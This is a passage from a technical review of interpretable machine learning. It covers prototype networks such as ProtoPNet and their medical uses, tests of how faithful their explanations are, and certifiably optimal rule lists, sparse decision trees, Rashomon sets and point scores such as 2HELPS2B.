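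Soria and colleagues added the names of the prototypes for their readers. A real ProtoPNet stores only vectors and the patches they came from, so people have to work out what each patch is meant to show. It also normally displays only the strongest matches, which may not be enough to guarantee the label.

### How the prototypes are learned

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat. In the first, an algorithm adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together to reduce

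classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where the λs set how much the two extra terms count. For each training image, the algorithm finds the smallest squared distance between any of the image's patches and any prototype of the image's own class. Clst is the average of these distances, so reducing it pulls patches and prototypes of the same class together. Sep is minus the corresponding average for prototypes of other classes, so reducing it pushes patches away from those. For example, suppose a photograph of an emperor penguin has a patch at squared distance 0.4 from an emperor prototype, another at 0.9 from a royal prototype, and none closer to either class. It then contributes 0.4 to the first average and −0.9 to the second. Without the second term, a prototype could more easily settle on something that both species have, such as a white belly.

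The second stage is projection. The algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class.

The third stage refits only the weights of the linear layer. The weight between a prototype and its own class starts at 1, and the weights between it and all other classes start at −0.5. The refit penalises the size of the weights to other classes, which pushes them towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning by elimination, such as labelling a bird an emperor penguin because it doesn't have a royal penguin's beak.

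People must label each training image with its species but need not mark heads or wings. In tests with six encoders, adding prototypes raised accuracy by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points for two and lowered it by 0.3 to 3.5 points for the other four. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8 per cent accuracy, about as good as some of the best networks of the time, but the explanation then draws on 30 prototypes per species instead of ten.

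### What projection secures

After projection, each prototype is the vector that the encoder produced for one patch of one training image. An auditor can look up that image and check its label and source, which is impossible when a prototype is an average of several cases.

Projection also moves the prototypes, and this could change the labels. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the prototypes move only a little compared with their distance from the input's patches, the score of the correct class falls by at most

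Δ = m · log( (1 + δ)(2 − δ) )

and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. An input that had the right label before projection keeps it if the top two classes were at least 2Δ apart. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is never below 6.9, so the lead has to be about 13.9 or more. That is a lot to ask. In the paper's example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarities for the head and wing add up to only 10.9. The proof also assumes weights of exactly 1 and 0 in the linear layer, which training only approaches. It explains why projection need not do much harm, but developers should still measure accuracy afterwards.

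Projection does not ensure that a patch is relevant. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes showed background, and they could remove many of these automatically because their nearest training patches came from several species. That check would miss a background that nearly always appears with one species, such as open water behind a seabird.

Projection also does not ensure that people will see the resemblance. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024) point out in *CaBRNet* that these explanations assume both that vectors close together in latent space belong to patches that look alike and that each vector describes one particular region of the picture. Several researchers have since tested and questioned these assumptions.

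A prototype also links a classification to the training data less completely than a stored case does. Deleting a prototype taken from a mislabelled photograph does not undo that photograph's effect on the encoder, which was trained on it and all the others.

### What later versions repair

Most later versions keep the encoder and the comparison with prototypes but change how many prototypes there are, what they can represent or how they lead to a label. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on such networks. The table lists the main faults that researchers have tried to fix.

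| Version | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare, ProtoPool | Different classes have nearly identical prototypes | Classes share prototypes |
| ProtoTree | The same, and a long sum to read | A decision tree tests for one prototype at a time |
| PIP-Net | Many redundant or irrelevant prototypes | Training penalises the number of prototypes |
| ProtoViT | A rectangular patch mixes several features | A prototype consists of smaller pieces that can shift |
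| ProtoPDebug, R3 | Prototypes show background or mean nothing to people | People give feedback on the prototypes, and the network is adjusted |

Sharing prototypes between classes makes the list shorter but not necessarily clearer. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study in which ProtoPool was significantly less interpretable than the original ProtoPNet. This may be because a patch from a sparrow is a confusing reason for calling a bird a finch, even if the two have the same wing bars.

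ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a path of questions about whether particular parts are present. The path is easier to follow, but many of its answers may be "absent", which brings back the reasoning by elimination that Chen and colleagues tried to reduce.

PIP-Net's linear layer has no negative weights, so a class can gain points only from parts that are present. If nothing in the picture resembles a prototype, as when the bird classifier in the earlier example receives a picture of an apple, all the scores stay low and the network can return no label. This safeguard would not help with an unfamiliar object that happens to match a prototype.

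ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to mix information between them. Each prototype consists of several small pieces, and ProtoViT filters out irrelevant pieces. This makes it easier to see which part of a patch matters, although a user still can't tell whether the network matched that part by colour, shape or texture.

Letting users edit prototypes may be the most useful repair where safety is at stake. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net for skin lesions that had learned a prototype of coloured patches, which appeared in the training images only with benign lesions. A doctor who sees this prototype will know at once that something is wrong. With ProtoPDebug, the doctor can flag it, and an extra term in the loss keeps the network from learning it again. R3 trains a second model to predict which prototypes people prefer, then uses that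 model's ratings to select and retrain prototypes. Both methods depend on good feedback. Accuracy can fall if people reject useful but unfamiliar features, and a malicious user could corrupt the model.

In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen (2026) adapt prototype networks to climate maps in which each layer, or channel, holds a different variable. Their network learns separate prototypes for each channel, so an explanation can match one variable to one past date and another variable to a different date. Where location matters, they also multiply each similarity by a learned weight for its position.

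None of these versions settles how many prototypes a network should have. Elhadri and colleagues also report that retraining the same network can produce noticeably different prototypes, so an applicant or patient could get a different explanation after a routine update even if the label stayed the same.

### Breast masses and expert-marked regions

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2 per cent chance of being malignant, so a label of "benign" or "malignant" alone gives them little help. They also assess the margin of the mass, which is more reassuring if it is clearly defined ("circumscribed") than if spikes radiate from it ("spiculated").

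The researchers first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on their images. Its accuracy was high, but it relied on regions with no medical relevance, so they had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. A new term in the loss penalised prototypes that responded outside the marked area, or anywhere on an image of another class. An expert's time is expensive, and this method needs little of it because most of the images needed only a box around the mass.

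IAIA-BL also averages each prototype's nine highest similarities across the grid's 14 × 14 positions, instead of keeping only the highest. Spikes can occur all around a mass, so this average measures their presence better than one patch could.

The final network has 11 prototypes. It uses a weighted sum of an image's similarities to them to score three types of margin, and a second weighted sum turns those scores into a probability of malignancy. The researchers trained this last step separately so that the malignancy labels could not influence how the network classified margins. A radiologist who disagrees with the network about the margin can therefore see that the malignancy estimate is based on a mistake, and overrule it.

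Barnett and colleagues report that IAIA-BL classifies margins no less accurately than an opaque network trained on the same data. Its area under the ROC curve for malignancy was 0.84, against 0.87 for the opaque network. This area is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant mass higher than a randomly chosen benign one. With only 78 test images, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a likely cause is that IAIA-BL estimates malignancy from the margin alone.

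The masses were also easier to classify than those in clinical practice. The researchers started with 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals, but left out 579 masses with obscured margins and 41 with a rare type of margin. They excluded obscured margins because these are weak evidence about malignancy and usually lead to more imaging. But this leaves IAIA-BL without a suitable label for more than half of the masses they collected. One radiologist supplied the margin labels, and radiologists often disagree about margins, so the model could match a label and still be wrong.

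### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and one trace can justify several diagnoses. This is a problem for ProtoPNet's training, which pushes the prototypes of one class away from examples of every other class, even when patients often have both conditions. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that lets prototypes of conditions that often occur together stay close, while separating those of unrelated conditions.

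*ProtoECGNet* also has separate branches that follow the way clinicians read a trace. The branch for heart rhythm uses whole traces as prototypes, because an irregular beat shows up only over time. The branch for the shape of individual waves uses short segments. A third branch compares whole traces to find abnormalities spread across the recording. The researchers tested the network on the 71 labels of PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, and describe its performance as competitive with opaque networks.

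Labelled ECGs are expensive, and an ordinary prototype network has to learn new prototypes for each new set of labels. ProtoSSL, by Song and colleagues (two of whom also worked on ProtoECGNet), first learns prototypes from unlabelled traces. Training makes the patterns of prototype similarity scores alike for two ECGs from the same patient and different for ECGs from different patients. An algorithm then assigns a fixed number of prototypes to each diagnosis, and projection attaches each prototype to a real trace with that diagnosis.

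Across six ECG datasets, ProtoSSL did better than prototype networks trained with labels when labelled data were scarce, and it worked with as few as 256 labelled examples. With further training, it also did better on the full datasets. People who compared the explanations rated ProtoSSL's more highly, but their ratings do not show that the explanations would improve diagnosis. The results are useful for hospitals with small archives, and they suggest that patterns people recognise can be found without labels.

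### Skin images and artefacts

IAIA-BL needs an expert to mark the relevant parts of images. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalProto, a network meant to separate disease from artefacts in skin images without such marks. It has two encoders, one meant for disease features and the other for artefacts. A training penalty minimises the information shared between the two sets of features. Each encoder has its own prototypes, and projection ties the disease prototypes to real images.

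To label a new image, CausalProto combines the image's disease features with each of 50 artefact prototypes, predicts a label for each combination and averages the predictions. This resembles asking what the diagnosis would be if the same lesion had appeared under 50 different sets of conditions. The averaging is meant to cancel out the influence of any artefacts in the image.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of each class that the model recognised, averaged over the classes. The standard networks were ResNet-50, EfficientNet and Swin-T.

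| Dataset | ProtoPNet | Best standard network | CausalProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (10,015 images) | 71.0 | 75.0 | 80.5 |
| ISIC 2019 (about 25,000 images) | 66.0 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| PAD-UFES-20 (2,298 smartphone images) | 58.0 | 61.5 | 70.0 |

These are large gains, and Jia and colleagues conclude that their method overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The results support the claim about accuracy, but the interpretability is doubtful because of how the network computes its final label. According to the paper's formula, a further neural network receives the disease features and the artefact prototypes, but not the similarities to the disease prototypes. The disease prototypes influence training, but unlike in the penguin example, the label is not derived from a sum of similarities to them. CausalProto is therefore closer to a twin system than to ProtoPNet when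 it shows a doctor a similar past lesion.

The evidence that the prototypes are free of artefacts is also weak. Jia and colleagues measure "purity", which is how consistently a prototype matches images of one class. On HAM10000 it rose from 0.52 for ProtoPNet to 0.82. But a prototype of the coloured patches that appeared only with benign lesions would be perfectly pure. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so any artefact that went with a diagnosis in training probably did in testing too. Images from a clinic where the artefacts and diagnoses are unrelated would be a much better test.

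## Whether prototype explanations match what the network computes

When ProtoPNet labels a photograph of a bird, it draws a box around part of the photograph and shows that part beside a patch from a training image, with a similarity score. Its design does not guarantee that the two patches look alike, that the score came only from what is inside the box, or that the matches shown were enough to determine the label. Most users will assume all three, and researchers have found trained networks for which each assumption fails.

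### Patches that are similar only to the network

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They trained several ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species and looked for failures in both directions.

They began with photographs that the network labelled correctly and in which it matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to a bird's head. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels to lower the similarity there and raise it elsewhere. It could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head, and still labelled the species correctly.

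The researchers tried to move the five strongest matches for each of 200 correctly labelled photographs. They moved at least one match in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0 per cent with another. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but also reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Noise like this does not arise by accident, so it matters mainly where someone has a reason to mislead. A company that controls the image could presumably move a match from a part that would cast doubt on the classifier to one that looks relevant, without changing the label. An auditor should therefore ask for the original image file as well as the explanation.

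The opposite failure can occur without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training images of 100 species and left the other 100 species alone. A similar difference could arise if a developer collected images from two sources. The networks were 80 to 82 per cent accurate on test images compressed in the same pattern, but only 45 to 50 per cent accurate on the original test images. That is roughly what we would expect if they still recognised most birds of the uncompressed species and very few of the others. They had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species.

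The explanations did not show that the network was relying on compression artefacts. For a compressed photograph, the network would match one bird's head to another's with a high score, which looks reasonable. The score fell sharply for the uncompressed version, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Nobody can see a compression artefact by looking at a picture of a head, whereas a doctor who looks at a prototype of the coloured patches in the skin images can see what is wrong with it.

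When the researchers instead compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, accuracy was between 75 and 78 per cent on both kinds of test image. The similarity scores also became steadier but still varied. However, a developer can use this remedy only after identifying the artefact responsible. In this experiment, the drop in accuracy on images without the artefact showed that something was wrong, and a developer could have run the same test on an opaque network.

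### What lies outside the box

ProtoPNet draws its box by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and enclosing the highest values. This assumes that the vector at the top left of the grid describes only the top left of the photograph. But each layer of the encoder mixes information from neighbouring positions, so the vector depends on a larger region, called its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) points out that in most prototype networks this region is the whole photograph.

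They also note that the correspondence between grid and photograph is easy to break, for example by swapping the grid's rows and columns. Because ProtoPNet ignores where the highest similarity occurs, the swap would move the boxes but leave every score and label unchanged.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested how much the rest of the photograph matters in practice. They took the strongest match in each test photograph of a bird and altered only the pixels outside its box, choosing the changes that would lower the similarity score most. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it should not change. With ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7 per cent on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent.

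Sacha and colleagues also propose a repair. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's box blanked out, and is penalized for any difference between the two similarity maps. They also mask random rectangles of the training images. The table shows the effect on four networks, including TesNet, which compares vectors by their direction instead of the distance between them. "Box shift" is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

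| Network | Box shift before and after repair | Fall in similarity before and after repair (%) | Accuracy on unaltered photographs before and after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0, 8.5 | 23.7, 1.7 | 76.4, 76.5 |
| TesNet | 16.0, 9.0 | 3.4, 0.1 | 81.6, 82.6 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7, 20.7 | 6.5, 1.7 | 82.5, 82.9 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8, 30.0 | 11.2, 8.4 | 80.8, 81.2 |

The repair did not reduce accuracy, although the penalty made training take about 40 per cent longer. The repair worked very well for ProtoPNet and hardly at all for ProtoPool. These figures include only the changes that the algorithm found, so the networks may depend more on the surroundings than the table shows. But the algorithm could alter pixels much more than in the experiment with the bird's stomach, and it chose the changes to do as much damage as possible, so an ordinary change of background might matter less.

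Carmichael and colleagues limit the receptive field in their network, PixPNet, by taking its grid from an earlier layer of the encoder, before information has spread across the whole photograph. They calculate exactly which pixels each vector depends on and mark that region. In one version, a vector depends on 9.7 per cent of the photograph, a square just under a third as wide as the photograph. Pixels outside the square cannot affect the similarity, which is a much stronger assurance than a test with altered images can give.

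They checked their maps by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in order of their rank on the map, highest first. With that version of PixPNet, restoring 13.0 per cent of the pixels recovered the original similarity. When they ranked the pixels by ProtoPNet's enlarged map instead, it took 84.1 per cent.

Carmichael and colleagues' results show a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, although they describe PixPNet as improving interpretability without a loss of accuracy. PixPNet was 75.3 per cent accurate when each vector depended on 9.7 per cent of the photograph, 79.8 per cent when it depended on about half, and 81.8 per cent when it depended on all of it. The most accurate version therefore has the fault they set out to fix. Their comparison with ProtoPNet, which was 80.2 per cent accurate, is unfair to PixPNet because ProtoPNet received photographs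 cropped to the bird and its published code used accuracy on the test images to guide training, which can inflate the result.

Even when a prototype explanation marks the exact image region the network used, it doesn't show which feature of that region mattered. If the region contains a bird's beak, the network may have responded to the beak's shape, its colour or the texture of the feathers behind it.

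### How many matches settle a label

If every box were accurate and every pair of patches looked alike, the displayed matches could still be too few to determine the label. In the penguin example, the highest similarities for the five prototypes were 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the label was "royal penguin". Suppose the network explains this by showing only the strongest match, the royal's beak, with its score of 8. Soria and colleagues imagine another photograph with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The strongest match is again the royal's beak at 8, so the explanation is the same. But the class scores are now

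emperor = 10·6 + 10·7 + 7·1 + 0·8 + 0·2 = 137

royal = 0·6 + 0·7 + 5·1 + 10·8 + 15·2 = 115

and the label is "emperor penguin". The royal's beak was a true part of the explanation for the first photograph, but it was not a sufficient explanation.

Soria and colleagues compute sufficient explanations from similarities to prototypes instead of from pixels. In their simplest method, the explanation lists the strongest matches in order, so every unlisted similarity must lie between 0 and the lowest one listed. To test a list, the program takes each rival class in turn and sets the unlisted similarities to favour that rival as much as possible. An unlisted prototype gets the highest possible value if it has more weight for the rival than for the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, no photograph that fits the list can get a different label.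 Otherwise, the program adds the next strongest match and repeats the test.

| Matches listed | Similarities that most favour the emperor | Emperor | Royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal's beak (8) | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0 | 216 | 120 |
| Royal's beak (8), emperor's neck patch (3) | 3, 3, 3, 8, 0 | 81 | 95 |

The match to the royal penguin's beak fails the test by itself, but it passes together with the second match, which is evidence for the emperor penguin. The second match helps because it is the next strongest, so no other prototype can have a similarity above 3. A user shown only the two patches would probably be confused about why an emperor penguin feature supports the label "royal penguin".

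Because each class score is a weighted sum, the program needs to check only one worst case per rival class, without the slow automated solvers that pixel-based sufficient explanations require. The researchers could therefore apply the method to ordinary image datasets. They trained one ProtoPNet on each dataset, starting with ten prototypes per class. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals, and CUB-200 contains photographs of the 200 bird species.

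| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Average number needed | For correct labels | For wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CUB-200 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

ProtoPNet's explanations normally show about ten matches. Soria and colleagues infer that nearly all such explanations are misleading for these networks, except on MNIST, but the averages do not quite establish this. Correct labels for cars needed only 12.3 matches on average, so many may have needed ten or fewer. An incomplete list also need not mislead a user who knows it is incomplete. But 239 pairs of bird patches are too many to study, so in practice the user of such a network must choose between an explanation short enough to read and one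 that guarantees the label.

The lists are long partly because the method's worst case may combine similarities that no real photograph could produce, just as a sufficient explanation of a loan decision covers applicants who could not exist. Soria and colleagues try to exclude some of these combinations by using the distances between prototypes, so that one distance stated in an explanation limits many others. For example, if a patch's vector is at distance 1 from the prototype for the royal's beak, and that prototype is at distance 5 from the one for the emperor's beak, the vector must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor's prototype, so the patch cannot be very similar to it.

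This method worked well on CIFAR-10, where 8.7 such distances were enough on average. It failed badly on the bird images, where the average explanation contained more than 10,000 distances. For wrong labels, the program had to list all 98,000, one for each pairing of the 49 positions with the 2,000 prototypes. A second method, which encloses the vector in a smaller and smaller sphere as the program adds distances, exceeded the two-day time limit on some of the datasets with larger images.

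Wherever the sample contained wrong labels, they needed longer explanations than correct ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that explanation length could warn of uncertainty. The size of the lead over the second class may be a simpler warning, since a narrow lead should also take more matches to secure, but the study did not compare it with length.

Their results come from a single trained network per dataset, and they tried the distance-based methods on only five images per class, except on CIFAR-10. They also had to loosen some bounds to allow for errors in the software that computes distances, which may have made explanations longer. The guarantee concerns similarity scores, not what people see in the patches, so the two-match explanation would still pass the test if compression had caused the royal's beak to score 8.

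### Other prototype networks

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation. The "Gaussian" network is a ProtoPNet in which each prototype has a learned spread as well as a position. For PIP-Net, *Beyond L2* tests two ways of listing prototypes, and the table shows the shorter result.

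| Network | CUB-200 (birds) | Oxford Pets | Oxford Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 99 | 199 |
| Gaussian | 95 | 63 | 257 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | training failed | training failed |
| TesNet | 58 | about 16 | 295 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 30 | 103 |

PIP-Net does well because its final layer has few weights and no negative ones. Only a few prototypes can add to the predicted class's score, so listing them gives that score exactly. The program then only has to show that no other class can reach that score, which is easier because no similarity in PIP-Net can exceed 1. Soria and colleagues recommend this kind of final layer for explanations with guarantees. They also write that PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on every dataset, but in their figures for pets, TesNet's were shorter.

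Explanation length also varies considerably between networks and between images. The ProtoPNet trained on birds for this paper needed 314 prototypes, compared with 239 for the earlier one, although both were about 84 per cent accurate. PIP-Net's average of 18 on the birds has a standard deviation of 38, so some photographs must need far more. A developer who promises short explanations should measure their length on the network people will use.

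### What "interpretable by design" can still claim

Defenders of prototype networks can reply that the networks' explanations are at least part of the computation. Carmichael and colleagues themselves say that post-hoc methods estimate an explanation, while a prototype network uses its explanation to make the prediction. This is true of the similarity scores, the weights and the final sum. If the royal's beak in the first penguin photograph had scored 1 instead of 8, the royal's total would have fallen from 115 to 45, and the emperor would have won with 47. A developer could delete a saliency map, by contrast, without changing any label.

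Carmichael and colleagues stress that the boxes and heat maps in earlier prototype networks do not follow from how those networks compute a label. ProtoPNet draws them after computing the similarities, and drawing them differently would not change the label, so in this respect they are post-hoc explanations. The resemblance between two patches is not part of the computation either, because the network compares vectors and the user has to work out what the patches have in common. Unfortunately, the pictures are also what make these explanations persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about models labelled "inherently interpretable" applies here with some force.

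"Interpretable by design" therefore fairly describes the last step of a prototype network. An auditor can check that step by hand and calculate exactly how removing a prototype would change the class scores. With a network like PIP-Net, the auditor may also get a fairly short list of matches that guarantees the label. But calling the network interpretable should not imply that anyone knows why the encoder gave a patch its similarity score.

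A developer who offers prototype pictures as evidence in a safety case should state how much of the image each vector depends on and measure how the scores change when the area around the pictured patch changes. They should also test the network on images from sources not used in training, since a hidden clue like JPEG compression will not show up in the prototypes.

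## Rule lists, sparse trees, point scores and additive models

In a prototype network, an auditor has to take the encoder on trust. Rule lists, small decision trees, point scores and additive models have no encoder, because they work on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. A person can follow every step from those columns to the label as long as the model is small. An algorithm that minimised only the error rate might produce two hundred rules where five would do, so most of these methods minimise error and size together. For rule lists and trees, Rudin writes the aim as finding the model f with the lowest value of

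(share of training examples that f mislabels) + λ · size(f)

The size is the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree, and λ is the penalty for each rule or leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

### Rule lists

Rudin gives this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
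2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the first rule does not apply but the second does, so the list predicts "arrest". With only one prior offence, she would reach the last line, which predicts "no arrest".

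*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, the algorithm that found this list. CORELS starts from a set of possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". For 6,907 people in Broward County, the researchers derived 13 yes-or-no features and combined them into about 122 conditions. Even this small set gives 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four.

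CORELS builds each list from the top and gives every rule the commoner label among the people it applies to. Later rules see only the people left over, so the mistakes that the first rules make are final. Any list with a given beginning must therefore score at least

(mistakes so far) / (number of training examples) + λ · (rules so far)

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, λ is 0.01, and the best list found so far makes 340 mistakes with three rules. Its score is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. CORELS then considers a list whose first two rules already make 355 mistakes. Even if the rest of the list made no mistakes, the score could not fall below 0.355 + 0.02 = 0.375, so CORELS discards every list that starts with those two rules. With 122 conditions, this removes 120 lists of three rules, 14,280 of four and almost 1.7 million of five. This kind of search is called branch and bound.

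CORELS uses other shortcuts to narrow its search. Each rule must correctly label at least a share λ of the training examples, because otherwise it cannot offset the penalty for adding it. If two lists begin with the same conditions in a different order, those beginnings cover the same examples, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this last shortcut. With it, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove that no other list was better.

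When CORELS has examined or ruled out every list, it issues a certificate of optimality, which proves that no list made from these conditions has a lower score on these training data at this value of λ. If the list performs badly, the developer knows the search did not cause the problem and can check the data or the conditions instead. The proof does not extend to new data or to conditions left out of the search.

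The choice of conditions can change a person's label. Rudin's list has an age band of 21 to 23. In another analysis of the same data, Angelino and colleagues used the bands 21 to 22 and 23 to 25 and ran CORELS on ten overlapping parts of the data. Seven of the ten lists had the same three rules as Rudin's, except that the age band was 21 to 22. The other three had a fourth rule, which predicts arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. For a man of 23 with two prior offences, Rudin's list predicts arrest, the new three-rule lists predict no arrest, and the four-rule lists predict arrest, although each list is provably the best for its own conditions and data.

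### Sparse trees

Most programs grow decision trees greedily, choosing the single test that best separates the classes and then repeating this within each branch. This can produce poor trees when features matter only in combination. Suppose a pump fails when exactly one of its two valves is open. Neither valve's position predicts failure by itself, so a greedy program may start with an irrelevant feature, while a tree that tests one valve and then the other is always right. The difference is usually smaller on real data. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) cite an average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and gaps of up to 10 points on some datasets, in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*.

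GOSDT, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020, finds the tree that minimizes error plus λ times the number of leaves. It relies on the fact that the best tree for a group of examples consists of a first test and the best tree for each of the two subgroups it creates. Different sequences of tests, such as age then sex or sex then age, often produce the same subgroup, so GOSDT solves it once and stores the answer.

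GOSDT also prunes its search. Each leaf adds λ plus its share of training mistakes to the score GOSDT minimises, so replacing a leaf with a split, which has at least two leaves, gives a total of at least 2λ. If λ is 0.02 and a leaf's mistakes amount to 1.5 per cent of the training data, the leaf adds 0.035 and any split would add at least 0.04, so there is no need to look for one. GOSDT also drops a test when the best score it could lead to is worse than one already found with another test.

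The search can still become very large, because the number of subgroups grows in the worst case as (2k)^d for k features and depth d. With 100 features and a depth of 5, that is 320 billion. SPLIT, a method by Babbar and colleagues, searches fully only near the top of the tree and assumes greedy choices below. Once the top is settled, it replaces the greedy lower parts with the best possible ones. This works because near-optimal trees tend to make greedy choices near their leaves. On bicycle rental records, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar results. SPLIT's tree is never worse on the training objective than a greedy one under the same limits, but SPLIT does not certify that its tree is the best.

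Researchers are still improving these searches. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) proposes a general framework for them that covers trees predicting numbers as well as labels, while *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) aims to handle larger problems by reducing the number of features and examples. An auditor should ask whether the proof of optimality still holds for the full data after such a reduction, which it does only if the omitted features and examples could not have changed the result. The same question applies when a developer turns a measurement such as blood pressure into a few yes-or-no thresholds before the search begins.

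### Every near-optimal tree

TreeFARMS, by Xin and colleagues (2022), extends GOSDT to list every tree of limited depth whose score is within ε of the best. These trees form the Rashomon set. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS in the same way.

An auditor can use the full set to test a developer's claim that could not be settled by examining one model, such as a lender's claim that its tree has to use the applicant's sex to be accurate. If the set contains a tree that does not use sex, the lender could switch to it and lose at most ε in accuracy. Otherwise, the lender has a proof that leaving out sex would reduce accuracy by more than ε, at least for trees of that depth on those data.

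The set also shows which decisions depend on an arbitrary choice of model. With λ at 0.02 and ε at 0.01, Babbar and colleagues list 27 near-optimal trees for the COMPAS data. If 14 of them predicted arrest for a defendant and 13 did not, the prediction would depend more on the choice of tree than on the data. That would be a good reason to leave the case to a judge.

The difficulty is again computing time. To measure how much each feature matters across all near-optimal trees, Babbar and colleagues computed the set of these trees for ten resampled versions of each dataset. For the bicycle data, this took nearly four hours with the full method and just over three minutes with RESPLIT, their approximation. On four of six datasets, more than 90 per cent of the trees that RESPLIT returned belonged to the true set. On an HIV dataset, only 243 of 460 did, although almost all of the rest were very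 close.

These figures measure how many of the returned trees are genuine, not how many genuine trees RESPLIT missed. Any missed trees matter little for average feature importance, which came out almost the same, but they matter a lot to the auditor looking for a tree that doesn't use sex as a feature, because failing to find one in an incomplete set doesn't prove that none exists.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) offers "anytime" enumeration, which lets a user stop the program early and still have results. Unlike TreeFARMS, it defines the margin as a percentage of the best score. If the best score is 0.30 and ε is 0.01, TreeFARMS includes trees that score up to 0.31, while SORTeD includes only those up to 0.303. A developer who reports that "every near-optimal tree" uses some feature should therefore state the margin and its definition.

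### Point scores

Doctors have used point scores for decades because they can add them up at the bedside. A common way to make one is to fit a weighted sum and round the weights, but Rudin warns that this tends to lose accuracy. RiskSLIM, which she developed with Berk Ustun, searches the whole-number weights directly. With y equal to +1 for people who had the outcome and −1 for the others, it minimises

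(1/n) · Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · s(xᵢ))) + λ · (number of features with points)

Here s(x) is a constant plus the person's points, and each feature's weight is a whole number from −10 to 10. The first term is a penalty that grows as the score favors the wrong class more strongly. With 20 features there are 21²⁰ possible sets of weights, or about 3 × 10²⁶. RiskSLIM makes the problem easier by replacing the curved penalty with flat surfaces that lie below it, and it adds more surfaces only where it finds a whole-number solution. According to Rudin, it can find the best scoring system, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of features.

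The best-known result is 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates a critically ill patient's risk of seizures from six findings (Struck et al., *JAMA Neurology*, 2017). These patients can have seizures with no visible convulsions, which doctors detect by recording the brain's electrical activity (an EEG), sometimes for days.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
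| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
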